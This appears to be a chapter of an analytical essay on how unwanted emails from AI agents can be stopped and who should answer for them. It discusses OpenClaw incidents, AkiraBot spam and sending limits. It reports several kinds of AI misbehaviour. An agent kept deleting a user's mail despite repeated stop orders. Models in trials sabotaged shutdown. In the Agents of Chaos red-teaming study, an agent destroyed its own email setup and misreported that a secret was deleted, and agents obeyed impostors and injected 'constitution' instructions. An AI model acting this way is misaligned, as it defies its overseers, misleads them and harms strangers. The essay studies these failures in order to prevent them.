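Perez notes that courts mostly act after the harm and depend on a victim who recognises the injury and can afford to bring a case. They do not always need to know the defendant's name. In 2011 the High Court in London granted an injunction against unidentified people to prevent them from spreading intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. Someone who receives an agent's emails could seek a similar injunction, but an unknown operator may never see it, so an order that the mail provider must carry out would help more.

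Governments can act much faster when a law gives them the authority. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore access worldwide until 1 July. An order like this would stop a spam-sending agent that ran on one of those models, but it would also interrupt the work of every other customer using them.

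The June order used export-control powers, because no American law specific to AI lets officials halt a running system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but it does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Perez proposes requiring a working means of stopping an agent at each point where someone could halt it, and giving public authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on.

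People often fail to stop harmful AI systems. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. He found no stop in roughly 80% of them. When a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the authority to intervene for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly the technical ability for physical harm and for agents. The 80% figure may be too high, since an incident report can leave out how the incident ended, but the contrast between the kinds of harm is still useful. Unwanted email from an agent resembles both groups, because mail providers have the technical means to stop it but often no clear reason to use them.

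### Boyd's messages and Yue's inbox

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 and had it send him a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reports that the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

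Boyd could trace the agent without help, and he was receiving the messages himself, so he was well placed to notice them quickly. The number was still large because software can send short messages very fast. At one message a second, an agent sends 500 in a little over eight minutes, and many people leave their phone in another room for longer than that.

Boyd's contacts had a harder choice. The messages probably came from his own account, so anyone who blocked the sender would have blocked Boyd too. Apple could have suspended the account, but that would have cut him off from his own messages. Outsiders can stop an agent with much less disruption if it has a separate account. The AI Village gave each of its agents one, so a recipient could block Claude Opus 4.5 and still receive emails from Sage's staff.

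Boyd later changed the code in his own copy of OpenClaw to make it safer. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was "simply not done yet" and was meant for people who understand the risks. That warning is reasonable for operators, but it does little to protect their contacts, who did not choose to install the software.

Summer Yue's case shows that an operator can notice the harm immediately and still be unable to end it. Yue is the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she gave the word. It began deleting messages anyway. Her screenshot, which Willison describes, includes these messages from her phone:

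| Time | Message from Yue |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | Asked the agent what it was doing |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept running commands to delete old email. Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini, the small computer hosting the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb". The account and the screenshot are her own, and Krebs on Security relies on her posts, so nobody has confirmed the story independently. She had little reason to invent it, since it is embarrassing for someone in her job.

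Yue blamed compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit it into the model's prompt. Her instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction disappeared when the software shortened the conversation.

This explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three later orders to stop. The software may have held her new messages until the current task ended, or the model may have received them and continued regardless. In either case, the order had to pass through the conversation, and the agent could keep deleting in the meantime. A developer can avoid this by having the program itself recognise a stop command and end the task without going through the model.

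Yue's agent damaged only her own inbox. If it had been emailing strangers, she could still have stopped it, but she would have had to make the same trip first. Someone away from home would have taken much longer.

### Do agents come with a stop button?

Staufer and colleagues recorded the features of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could work without supervision but had no such documentation: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work. Some business products offered only a way to stop all of a company's agents at once or withdraw them from use.

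People are slower to use an off switch that stops all of a company's agents at once. Suppose a company has one agent that answers customers and another that sends sales emails. If the sales agent starts writing to strangers, the company can stop it only by also stopping the customer service agent, which leaves customers without answers. A manager who has seen a single complaint may well wait for another before shutting both agents down.

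According to the Index, users of five of the 30 agents could not easily step in or redirect a task until it had finished. A stop button is also of little use to an operator who does not know that the agent is doing anything wrong, and 12 of the agents had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit.

These results describe what companies publish. The researchers read documentation and tried some demonstrations but did not test whether the stop functions worked. An agent may have a stop function that its documentation doesn't mention, and a documented one may fail as Yue's messages did. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. OpenClaw is not among the 30 agents, so the Index has no figures for the software that Boyd and Yue used.

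### A new prompt or a closed mailbox

Binksmith ended the AI Village's Christmas emails by changing the agents' instructions, and he left their mailboxes open. Willison noted that if the mailboxes had been closed, the agents could have opened webmail accounts elsewhere. Closing a mailbox may therefore not be as strong a measure as it seems, even though Google's servers would enforce it whatever the agents wrote.

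Closing an agent's mailbox blocks only that account, not others the agent might open. An instruction not to email strangers covers every account, but it works only if the agent obeys it. It also covers only what its author thought of, and the Village's agents turned to GitHub within the hour.

Laboratory studies suggest that operators should not rely on an agent's obedience alone to stop it. Perez reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

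The researchers designed those trials to provoke resistance, so 97% is a poor guide to daily use. Perez contrasts it with a rate of about 16% on a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. The Village's agents also accepted Binksmith's email ban, though an agent has less reason to resist a ban on one activity than a shutdown. The experiments are a good reason to add a second barrier, but they do not show that an agent like Opus 4.5 would probably have disobeyed.

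The best second barrier is outside the model. Sage could have left the mailboxes open for incoming mail and used its own software to block any message to a new address. It could also have blocked the sign-up pages of the main webmail services. An agent might still have found a small provider that Sage hadn't blocked, but only by breaking a clear instruction and getting around a block.

Closing the mailboxes would also have hurt the people who had received emails, because their complaints would have bounced and the agents could not have apologised or corrected anything. Perez compares badly planned stops to cutting the power at a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Email is much less dangerous, but the order of events still matters. If an agent has told fifty charities that Heifer endorsed its web tool and is halfway through sending corrections,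 closing its mailbox leaves twenty-five charities with the false version. Binksmith's rule sensibly allowed replies to people who had written first.

### AkiraBot and its OpenAI key

AkiraBot shows what a model provider can achieve by closing an account, and how late that may happen. The program posts advertisements for search-engine services in the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. It is less autonomous than the Village's agents, because a fixed script chooses the sites and posts the messages while the model only writes the text. The script copied some of each site's content and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write a message that mentioned it. No two advertisements were quite the same, so spam filters could not detect them by looking for repeated wording.

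SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* reports that copies of the spam program contained files dating back to September 2024. Logs from January 2025 listed more than 80,000 websites that had received spam and only about 11,000 failures. Across all the logs, the program had targeted more than 420,000 sites.

After SentinelLABS shared its findings on the spam program AkiraBot, OpenAI disabled the key the program used to call its model, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025) reported in April. By then AkiraBot had been operating for about seven months, with logged spam covering about four of them, and OpenAI had processed its requests throughout. Each request asked a "helpful assistant" to write a marketing message. A single one would have looked ordinary, because thousands of honest businesses ask for the same thing, but a very large number from one customer, each about a different small website,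 might have looked suspicious.

SentinelLABS could identify the account easily because the program's author had written one of two keys into every copy of the code. Someone who receives spam through a contact form doesn't have the key and would need something like a canary search to connect the message to an account.

Losing a key also does not disable the rest of the program. AkiraBot used services for getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It sent its traffic through many intermediary computers and rotated the web addresses it advertised. The operator could have opened a new OpenAI account, used another company's model or gone back to a fixed text. A fixed text would have been easier to filter, so OpenAI's action was useful even if the spam continued. SentinelLABS considered the advertised web addresses the easiest thing to block, and websites can block them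 without help from any AI company.

### The cost of each delay

The number of messages an agent sends before someone stops it depends on its speed and on three delays:

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

N is the number of messages and r is the sending rate. The delays are the time until someone notices the harm (t₁), the time to trace it to a party or account (t₂), and the time that party takes to act (t₃).

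The three logged emails that Opus 4.5 sent on Christmas morning were 14 and 15 minutes apart, which gives a realistic rate of about four an hour. Google limits a paid Workspace account to 2,000 messages in any 24 hours, which would cap a much faster sender.

The delays below are invented examples, and the agent runs without a break.

| Who stops the agent | Noticing | Tracing | Acting | Messages at 4 an hour | Messages at 2,000 a day |
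|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who is watching | 25 minutes | None | 5 minutes | 2 | 42 |
| Operator who checks the next morning | 12 hours | None | Seconds | 48 | 1,000 |
| Mail provider, after a complaint | 1 day | None | 2 days | 288 | 6,000 |
| Model provider, after a canary search | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day | 480 | 10,000 |
| Mail provider, after a court order | 1 day | 3 days | 26 days | 2,880 | 60,000 |

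The figures in the last column are based on an agent that spreads its messages evenly over the day. Google's limit is a daily total, so an agent could send all 2,000 in the first half-hour, before even a watchful operator could stop it.

Saving an hour on any of the delays prevents the same number of messages, so it makes sense to shorten the longest one. For the operator who checks the next morning, a faster off switch would prevent almost none of the emails. An alert each time the agent has written to ten new people would reach that operator after two and a half hours and prevent about 38 of the 48 emails. For a recipient who wants a court order, the legal process causes most of the delay, so quicker tracing would help only slightly.

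In the Christmas case, tracing took no time because Sage ran the agents itself. Binksmith announced his rule a little over 23 hours after the email to Rob Pike. Opus would have sent about 93 more emails in that time if it had kept up its pace nonstop. The real number must have been lower, since the Village runs its agents for only part of each day, but that estimate covers only one of the project's ten agents.

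By the same rough calculation, if AkiraBot reached 80,000 websites in four months, it averaged about 670 a day. If a report had led OpenAI to act within the first week, the total would have stayed around 4,700, provided the operator did not get a new API key.

The formula works less well when one command can affect many people. Yue's agent deleted her messages in bulk, and one of its commands was meant to remove every message older than a certain date except those on a keep list. An agent that controls a mailing list could reach ten thousand people with one command. In such cases, only a check before the action would help, because no one could notice and react in time.

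### Sending limits

Of the ways to stop an agent in the table of parties, only a sending limit works without anyone noticing or tracing the harm. Google limits a paid account to 2,000 messages a day, or 1,500 if the user sends them with its mail-merge tool, and a trial account to 500. It also allows no more than 2,000 different recipients outside the user's organisation. A user who exceeds a limit cannot send new messages for up to 24 hours but still receives email, including complaints. Google may permanently restrict accounts that send spam.

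Under Microsoft's *Sending limits in Outlook.com*, subscribers can email up to 5,000 recipients a day, but only 1,000 of those can be people they have never emailed before. New accounts have a lower limit until they build up some credibility. These limits make the webmail account that Willison imagined a weaker replacement for the mailbox an agent has just lost.

None of these limits would have affected Opus. At four emails an hour, it would send 96 a day, about a twentieth of what Google allows. The ten Village agents could together have sent 20,000 a day without exceeding the limits on their separate accounts. The limits didn't apply to AkiraBot at all, since it used website forms instead of a mailbox.

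Mail providers could lower the limits, but they would soon inconvenience people with good reasons to write to many others, such as conference organisers. An operator can be much stricter because it knows what the agent is for. An agent that manages a person's appointments might need to contact five new people a day. If the software enforces that limit outside the model, an agent neglected for a month can send at most about 150 unwanted emails, compared with 2,880 at Opus's pace. A low limit also reduces the harm when an agent is stopped slowly, since the five days in the canary example would allow 25 emails instead of 480.

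### An open-weight model at home

When an operator runs an open-weight model at home, there is no provider account to close, and the company that released the model cannot recall the copy. OpenAI could not have disabled AkiraBot's key if the bot had used such a model.

Parties other than the model's developer can still stop or limit an agent that runs on an open-weight model. Suppose someone runs an agent like Opus on such a model at home and gives it a Gmail account. The operator can switch off the computer, and the internet provider can disconnect the house, although that would also cut off everyone else who lives there. Google can close the mailbox, whichever model wrote the email. Recipients and their mail providers can block the address, and a court can give orders to any of these parties.

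Such an agent is harder to stop mainly because the remaining parties have less information. A model provider might have noticed from the prompts that the agent was writing to a long list of strangers. Google sees only a mailbox that sends four polite emails an hour, and each recipient sees only one email. The first complaint therefore matters more, and it has to go to the mail provider.

An operator could avoid Google as well by running a mail server at home. But many receiving servers flag or refuse email from an address with no history of legitimate mail, and a blocklist could include that address without affecting millions of other users. Relying on fewer outside companies leaves fewer that can stop the agent, but it also makes the agent's email easier to distinguish from everyone else's.

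## Who ought to answer for the harm

The party that can stop an agent is often not the one that should answer for it. It is hard to say who should, partly because people use the word "responsible" for at least four things:

- **Cause.** The party did something that helped to bring about the harm.
- **Task.** It was the party's job to prevent the harm.
- **Answerability.** The party owes the people affected an explanation and a repair, such as a correction, and should accept any blame that is due.
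- **Blame.** The party deserves criticism because it knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently.

If a driver's well-maintained brakes fail without warning and the car hits another, the driver has caused the collision but doesn't deserve blame for it. The driver should still stop, explain what happened and help to get the other car repaired.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew up a similar list in 1968, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) revises it for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. Someone who receives an unwanted thank-you email may have no right to compensation, but can still reasonably expect the operator to explain the email and stop any more from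 being sent.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions.
2. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator control by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for its normal operation, and the manufacturer for any departure from the specification.
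3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible, and society must give up such machines or accept a gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias adds that software agents act outside their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight is in the same position.

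The argument is weaker for unwanted email than for lifts. Binksmith could have predicted that Claude Opus 4.5 would email somebody, though not that it would email Rob Pike. Matthias rejects this kind of answer, because a statistic about how often lifts work well does not rule out a particular error. But people often deserve blame for risks of this kind, as when someone throws a bottle from a balcony into a crowded street without knowing whom it will hit.

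Matthias also considers a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He argues that requiring an experienced pathologist to check each diagnosis would be pointless, because the machine is meant for places that don't have one. Sage did have staff at Christmas who could have read emails before the agents sent them, and it later gave them that job.

There can still be real gaps in responsibility. Suppose a careful operator allows an agent to email only five colleagues, but an unknown fault in the mail program adds a stranger to the list. If the agent then emails the stranger, nobody deserves blame. Matthias notes that society already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and spreads their cost, for example through insurance.

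### Many hands and the nearest human

Blame can also be hard to assign when many people contributed to the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this problem "many hands" in 1996 and described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a person, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, apply all four to machine learning.

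All but the last of these barriers are easy to recognise in the Village emails. Anthropic trained some of the models, Sage wrote the agent software and set the goal, and Google delivered the messages. Anyone could say that agents make mistakes, or that the agent did it. Several parties contributed, but it does not follow that nobody is responsible. If two lifeguards are on duty and neither watches the pool, each has failed to do the job.

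The opposite danger is that all the blame falls on whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises a moral crumple zone as a situation in which the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

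Summer Yue could easily have ended up in that position. If her OpenClaw agent had emailed strangers instead of deleting her own messages, she would have owed them an explanation. But blaming only her would have drawn attention away from the software that let the agent continue after she told it to stop.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four kinds of responsibility gap, and that these can also arise with systems that don't learn. The examples below apply their categories to agents.

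| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who meets the conditions for blame | An unknown fault adds a stranger to a careful operator's mailing list |
| Moral accountability | The ability of the people involved to explain what happened | Sage can publish the transcripts but may not know why Claude Opus 4.1 contradicted its own note of Heifer's rejection |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | A council's agent sends residents false tax reminders, and the council refers their questions to a contractor |
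| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | An operator gives an agent a mailbox without considering whom it might write to |

The Village mainly had a gap in active responsibility. Binksmith admitted that the team had not given much thought to unsolicited email before the complaints. This gap is much easier to close than the one Matthias described, because an operator has to think ahead but does not have to predict every action of a machine.

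Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position "fatalism" and contrast it with "deflationism", the view that the responsibility gap is neither new nor a problem. They cite Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. People accept this if the risk was as low as technically possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. This reply is strong for self-driving cars but weaker for an agent that can send email, because having a person approve the first email to any stranger is an obvious precaution.

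### Agents of Chaos

An agent's operator seems the natural person to answer for it, but the agent may take orders from other people. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this with six OpenClaw agents. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, and the agents had email accounts, Discord access and unrestricted use of the command line. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

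One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep an invented password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up, which the researcher had twice approved, and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's operator could still see the email on the mail provider's website, and had to reinstall the mail software.

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who may have been at fault: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the operator who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the command line, and the model provider whose training left it open to such pressure. They don't choose among the five. But by their own account, the project team decided to leave the command line unrestricted, so the operator bears more responsibility for that decision than OpenClaw's developers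 do.

Other agents and requests produced similar results. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine of them. The impersonation that Perez describes, in which a stranger took the name of an agent's owner, also comes from this study. Ash detected the false name in a channel where it had already interacted with the impostor, but accepted it in a new private channel.

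The case closest to unwanted mass email happened after the two weeks ended. A researcher again posed as Ash's operator, claimed that a named man was threatening to harm him and all Jews, and told Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. When Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a temporary account suspension for an unrelated reason blocked the post but did not affect the emails.

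Shapira and colleagues conclude from such cases that people often hold the operator responsible, but that agents do not reliably act as if they answer to the operator. They argue that agents cannot reliably tell whom they serve and whom their actions affect, so they tend to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

The agents sometimes did well, so "not reliably" is a fair description. After a researcher pressured Ash into agreeing to leave a Discord server, its operator reversed the decision with one message. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after several attempts to convince it that the exercise was harmless.

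The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, did not record every unsuccessful attempt and started most of the agents' actions themselves. They also did not repeat the same request with a different model or stricter settings, which would have helped show whose decision caused the failure. Even a perfect experiment of that kind would establish only what caused the harm. Deciding who should answer for it also requires a view about what the parties owe to strangers.

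### The case for the operator

The argument that the operator should answer has four premises:

1. The operator set the goal and gave the agent its tools.
2. The operator could foresee that the agent would contact strangers.
3. The operator could have prevented this cheaply.
4. People who start an activity for their own purposes should answer for harm to strangers that they could foresee and cheaply prevent.

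The obvious objection to the premise about goals is that setting a goal differs from choosing an action. Binksmith asked for acts of kindness but did not ask for emails. An act counted only if someone confirmed that it was welcome, yet GPT-5.2 told The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, that it did not need to reply. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Because the request is general, it is hard to connect the user to the copying.

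Mukherjee and Chang think an agent's independence should not protect the people behind it. They would examine how the system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and then trace these features to human decisions. This seems right for email, because an operator who gives an agent a vague goal and a mailbox has decided to let it choose the recipients.

Foresight is harder to judge because an operator may expect an action without expecting the harm. The Village's agents had emailed charities less than two months before Christmas, so it was easy to foresee that they would email more strangers. But Binksmith told Willison that people's reactions were "more negative than we would have predicted". If so, he deserves less blame for the anger than if he had expected it. He still had a duty to give the recipients an explanation and to stop the agents from emailing other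 people.

It is also debatable whether Sage could easily have prevented the harm. An autonomous agent loses much of its value if a person must approve every action, and Sage wanted to see what agents would do without close direction. But Sage could have required approval only for emails to strangers. AI Digest's account mentions 101 emails over the four days. At a minute each, one person could have read them all in about an hour and forty minutes. Sage and its readers also benefited from the experiment, while it took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part. Willison goes further and argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

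The fourth premise could turn operators into moral crumple zones. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home may not understand what its settings allow or be able to write a safer version. This is a good reason to ask more of Sage, which wrote its own software, than of a beginner. But the beginner still has a duty to answer for the harm, because someone who does not understand what an agent can do with a mailbox can avoid giving it one.

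### The case for the model provider and the agent software developer

An operator can correct one agent, but the companies and projects behind it can correct thousands. The argument for holding them answerable runs as follows:

1. The model provider and the agent software developer shaped how the agent behaves.
2. They can change that behaviour for many users at once.
3. Those who shape a product's behaviour and can correct it widely should answer for harm that the behaviour regularly causes.

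The model matters as well as the operator's instructions, though a provider may argue that its model writes millions of harmless messages and that the instructions made the difference. In the Village's autumn campaigns, seven emails by Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate, while most of those by the Claude models contained false statements. Shapira and colleagues also saw a provider impose a limit that the operator had not asked for. Their agent Quinn, which used Kimi K2.5 through the provider's own service, repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" on politically sensitive subjects, such as the prison sentence of the Hong Kong newspaper owner Jimmy Lai.

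A change that applies to everyone can also do damage. Job applicants, journalists and people reporting security problems have good reasons to write to strangers, and a model that refused to help them would be worse. The agent could instead ask the operator for approval. The developer of the agent software is better placed to arrange this than the model provider, because that software controls what the agent sends. Operators still have to install the update, so the developer's duty to fix the software does not relieve them of their own duty.

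The third premise seems to prove too much, since a company that makes a word processor does not answer for every libel typed with it. But a word processor, unlike an agent, does not pick the victim or send the letter. On Matthias's account, a manufacturer passes responsibility to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. If so, a developer who cannot specify this has not passed on all of the responsibility, though Matthias draws a different conclusion. Peter Steinberger warned operators that OpenClaw was unfinished, which gave them reason to be careful but did not tell them what to expect. Matthias does accept that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

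This supports a provider's duty to warn users, investigate complaints and correct harmful patterns, but it supports little responsibility for a single unwanted email. Anthropic did not need to apologise to Pike, because it had not chosen the goal or supplied the mailbox. If Anthropic learned that its models regularly invented endorsements in their operators' emails, it would owe the public an explanation of what it was doing about the problem.

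### The case for the home platform

A forum such as Moltbook can influence what its members do elsewhere, which leads to a narrower argument:

1. The home platform decides how agents interact there, including what they read and how often.
2. Those decisions can spread a harmful instruction or a false claim.
3. An organisation that designs such an environment should answer for the harm that its design adds.

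Mukherjee and Chang's "Operational Agency Graph" offers a way to examine this influence. It maps the causal links between people, organisations and AI systems so that a court can divide culpability among developers, companies that adapt a model, deployers and users. That list does not include forums, but a graph of the case could, because a forum's decisions can connect one agent's post to another agent's email.

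Moltbook should answer for what it puts in the checklist it gives agents, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents follow it. Moltbook could object that it is only a noticeboard and that operators choose to send their agents there, but the checklist gives it more influence than an ordinary noticeboard has.

Contact between agents can also prevent harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to manipulate them both, and Mira became more cautious. But in the same study, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to store a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special instructions, and Ash followed one of them by trying to make other agents shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Both warnings and bad instructions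 can spread through a forum, and the platform's design affects which ones agents see.

The platform's best defence is that it cannot see or stop an agent's email. It should therefore answer only for what it controls, such as a post that it kept showing to agents after someone reported it. If no post contributed to the email, the platform is not responsible for the harm.

### One email, four origins

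The three arguments give different results depending on how an email came about. Suppose that an agent with a Moltbook account writes to the director of a small charity, whom neither it nor its operator knows. The email falsely claims that a famous charity recommends a certain web tool. The director reads exactly the same words in each of these versions:

- **On instruction.** The operator told the agent to make the claim, knowing that it was false.
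- **Under a vague goal.** The operator asked the agent to help charities find useful software, and the agent invented the recommendation.
- **After another agent's post.** With the same goal, the agent repeated a claim from Moltbook that another agent had posted by mistake.
- **After a hijacking.** Someone hid text in a Moltbook post that directed any agent reading it to send the email.

| Origin | Main cause | Who had the task of preventing it? | Who owes an explanation or repair? | Who deserves blame? |
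|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The operator's order | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Vague goal | The goal and the model's invention | The operator, and the developer through its default settings | The operator, and the provider if this happens regularly | The operator, for allowing unreviewed email to strangers |
| Another agent's post | The mistaken post and the agent's trust in it | Both agents' operators | Both operators, and Moltbook if it had ignored a report | Perhaps nobody, if everyone took reasonable care |
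| Hijacking | The hidden text | The operator, the developer and Moltbook | The operator, and the attacker if anyone can find them | The attacker, and anyone who carelessly left the agent exposed |

The operator owes the director an explanation in every version, because the director needs one however the false claim arose. The operator has the Sent folder and can correct the claim from the same address, which nobody else can do as easily. Asking for a correction is much milder than calling the operator a liar, so it is reasonable even if the agent was hijacked.

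How much an operator is to blame depends on what the operator knew. An operator who orders a lie knows it is a lie, while one who sets a vague goal knows only that agents sometimes invent things. That is a reason to check the agents' emails, and it becomes stronger with each warning. By December, Tekofsky had published her findings about the autumn emails, so Sage had less excuse for letting its agents email strangers than it had in October.

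The model provider bears little responsibility when the operator tells the agent to make a false claim, unless the prompt reveals that the claim is false, because the provider cannot check every endorsement in a marketing email. It bears more responsibility when the model makes up the claim, since training can make this less likely.

Moltbook could share responsibility only in the last two versions. If a member reports the mistaken post on Monday and Moltbook still shows it to agents on Wednesday, the site has contributed to every email that follows. If nobody has reported the post and it looks like ordinary news, Moltbook has done nothing wrong. The version with the mistaken post is also the closest to Matthias's gap, because two careful operators and a careful forum could together produce a false email for which nobody deserves blame. The director would still be entitled to a correction.

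In the hijacking, most of the blame belongs to the person who hid the text. How much the others deserve depends on what they could have done to prevent it. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text, so prompt injection is a built-in weakness that developers can't simply fix. That partly excuses a developer who fails to eliminate it. It also means operators and developers should expect it when they let an agent both read strangers' posts and write to strangers. If the software had allowed the agent to email only people its operator knew, the hidden text could not have reached the director.

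### Can the agent itself answer?

An agent can be responsible in a limited sense. Its actions can cause harm, and its operator can give it the task of checking its own emails. It can also partly answer for the harm by writing an explanation and sending corrections to everyone it misled.

The agent's explanation may be wrong, however. Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. In another test, it announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then responded again when someone new addressed it. The operator should therefore check an agent's account against the records before sending that account to anyone.

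An agent also has no property of its own to pay for the damage. Mukherjee and Chang describe an arrangement in Roman law for enslaved people, who had no legal personhood either. A master could give an enslaved person a fund to do business with, and creditors could claim up to the value of that fund. If the master had ordered the transaction, he was liable for the full amount. An operator could similarly set money aside for people whom an agent harms, which might get them paid sooner, though the money would still come from the operator.

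It is harder to say whether an agent can deserve blame. Someone usually deserves blame only if they could understand that an action was wrong and act on that understanding. The Village's agents changed their behaviour after complaints and a new instruction, which is part of what people want from a person they criticise. But this does not show that the agents understood that they had done wrong, and an operator can erase the change by deleting the agent's notes. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that their agents are moral agents, and use "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

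Even if some future agent could deserve blame, so could its operator. A parent who gives a ten-year-old the car keys can still be criticised, even if the child should have known better. Blaming only the agent would let the operator use it as a scapegoat, one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described. If an agent writes an apology for its emails, a person should check and sign it.

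## Spam and computer-access law

An operator can owe people an explanation for an agent's emails without having broken any law. Legislators wrote the relevant laws to regulate human marketers and hackers. Anti-spam laws mostly regulate advertising, so they don't cover many of the emails that agents have sent to strangers. Anti-hacking laws cover breaking into computers, but usually only when a person meant to break in.

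### What CAN-SPAM covers

The main American law on spam is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, whose text appears in the United States Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Spam* explains that the Act lets marketers send unsolicited email as long as they follow certain rules, such as letting recipients opt out of later messages.

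Three emails show how far the Act reaches:

- **The thank-you note.** Claude Opus 4.5 thanks Rob Pike for his work.
- **The appeal.** An agent working for a small charity asks a larger NGO to donate to a vaccination fund.
- **The sales campaign.** A software company tells its agent to find customers for an accounting app, and the agent writes to forty freelance designers.

Almost all of the Act's rules apply only to commercial email, meaning email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The thank-you note therefore falls outside those rules. It contained a link to the AI Village's site, but under the Act a link does not make an email commercial if the email's main purpose is something else. The Village is a non-profit's research project and was not selling anything to Pike, even if someone might argue that the whole Christmas campaign was publicity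 for it.

The appeal is also outside the Act, because a request for a donation does not promote a commercial product. This depends on the email's content, not the charity's status. If the charity's agent had written mainly to sell T-shirts, the email could have been commercial. The Village's emails to charities about its free benefits tool were probably not commercial.

The Act does cover the sales campaign. Each email must identify itself as an advertisement and include a valid postal address and a working way to opt out. The subject line and header, including the sender's address, must not be misleading. If a designer opts out, the company has ten business days to stop emailing them.

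Agents can easily break some of these rules by accident. If an agent's software shortens its notes and drops a designer's request to opt out, the agent may email that designer again a month later. The company should keep the opt-out list in its mailing software rather than rely on the agent's memory. The opt-out address must also work for at least 30 days after each email. A company that closes the agent's mailbox the day after it sends emails may break this rule, unless the emails offered another way to opt out, such as a web page.

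The Act does little about false statements in the body of an email. If the sales emails had included the Village's false claim that Heifer International endorsed the product, the header and subject-line rules would not have covered it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could still treat the claim as deceptive advertising under its general powers.

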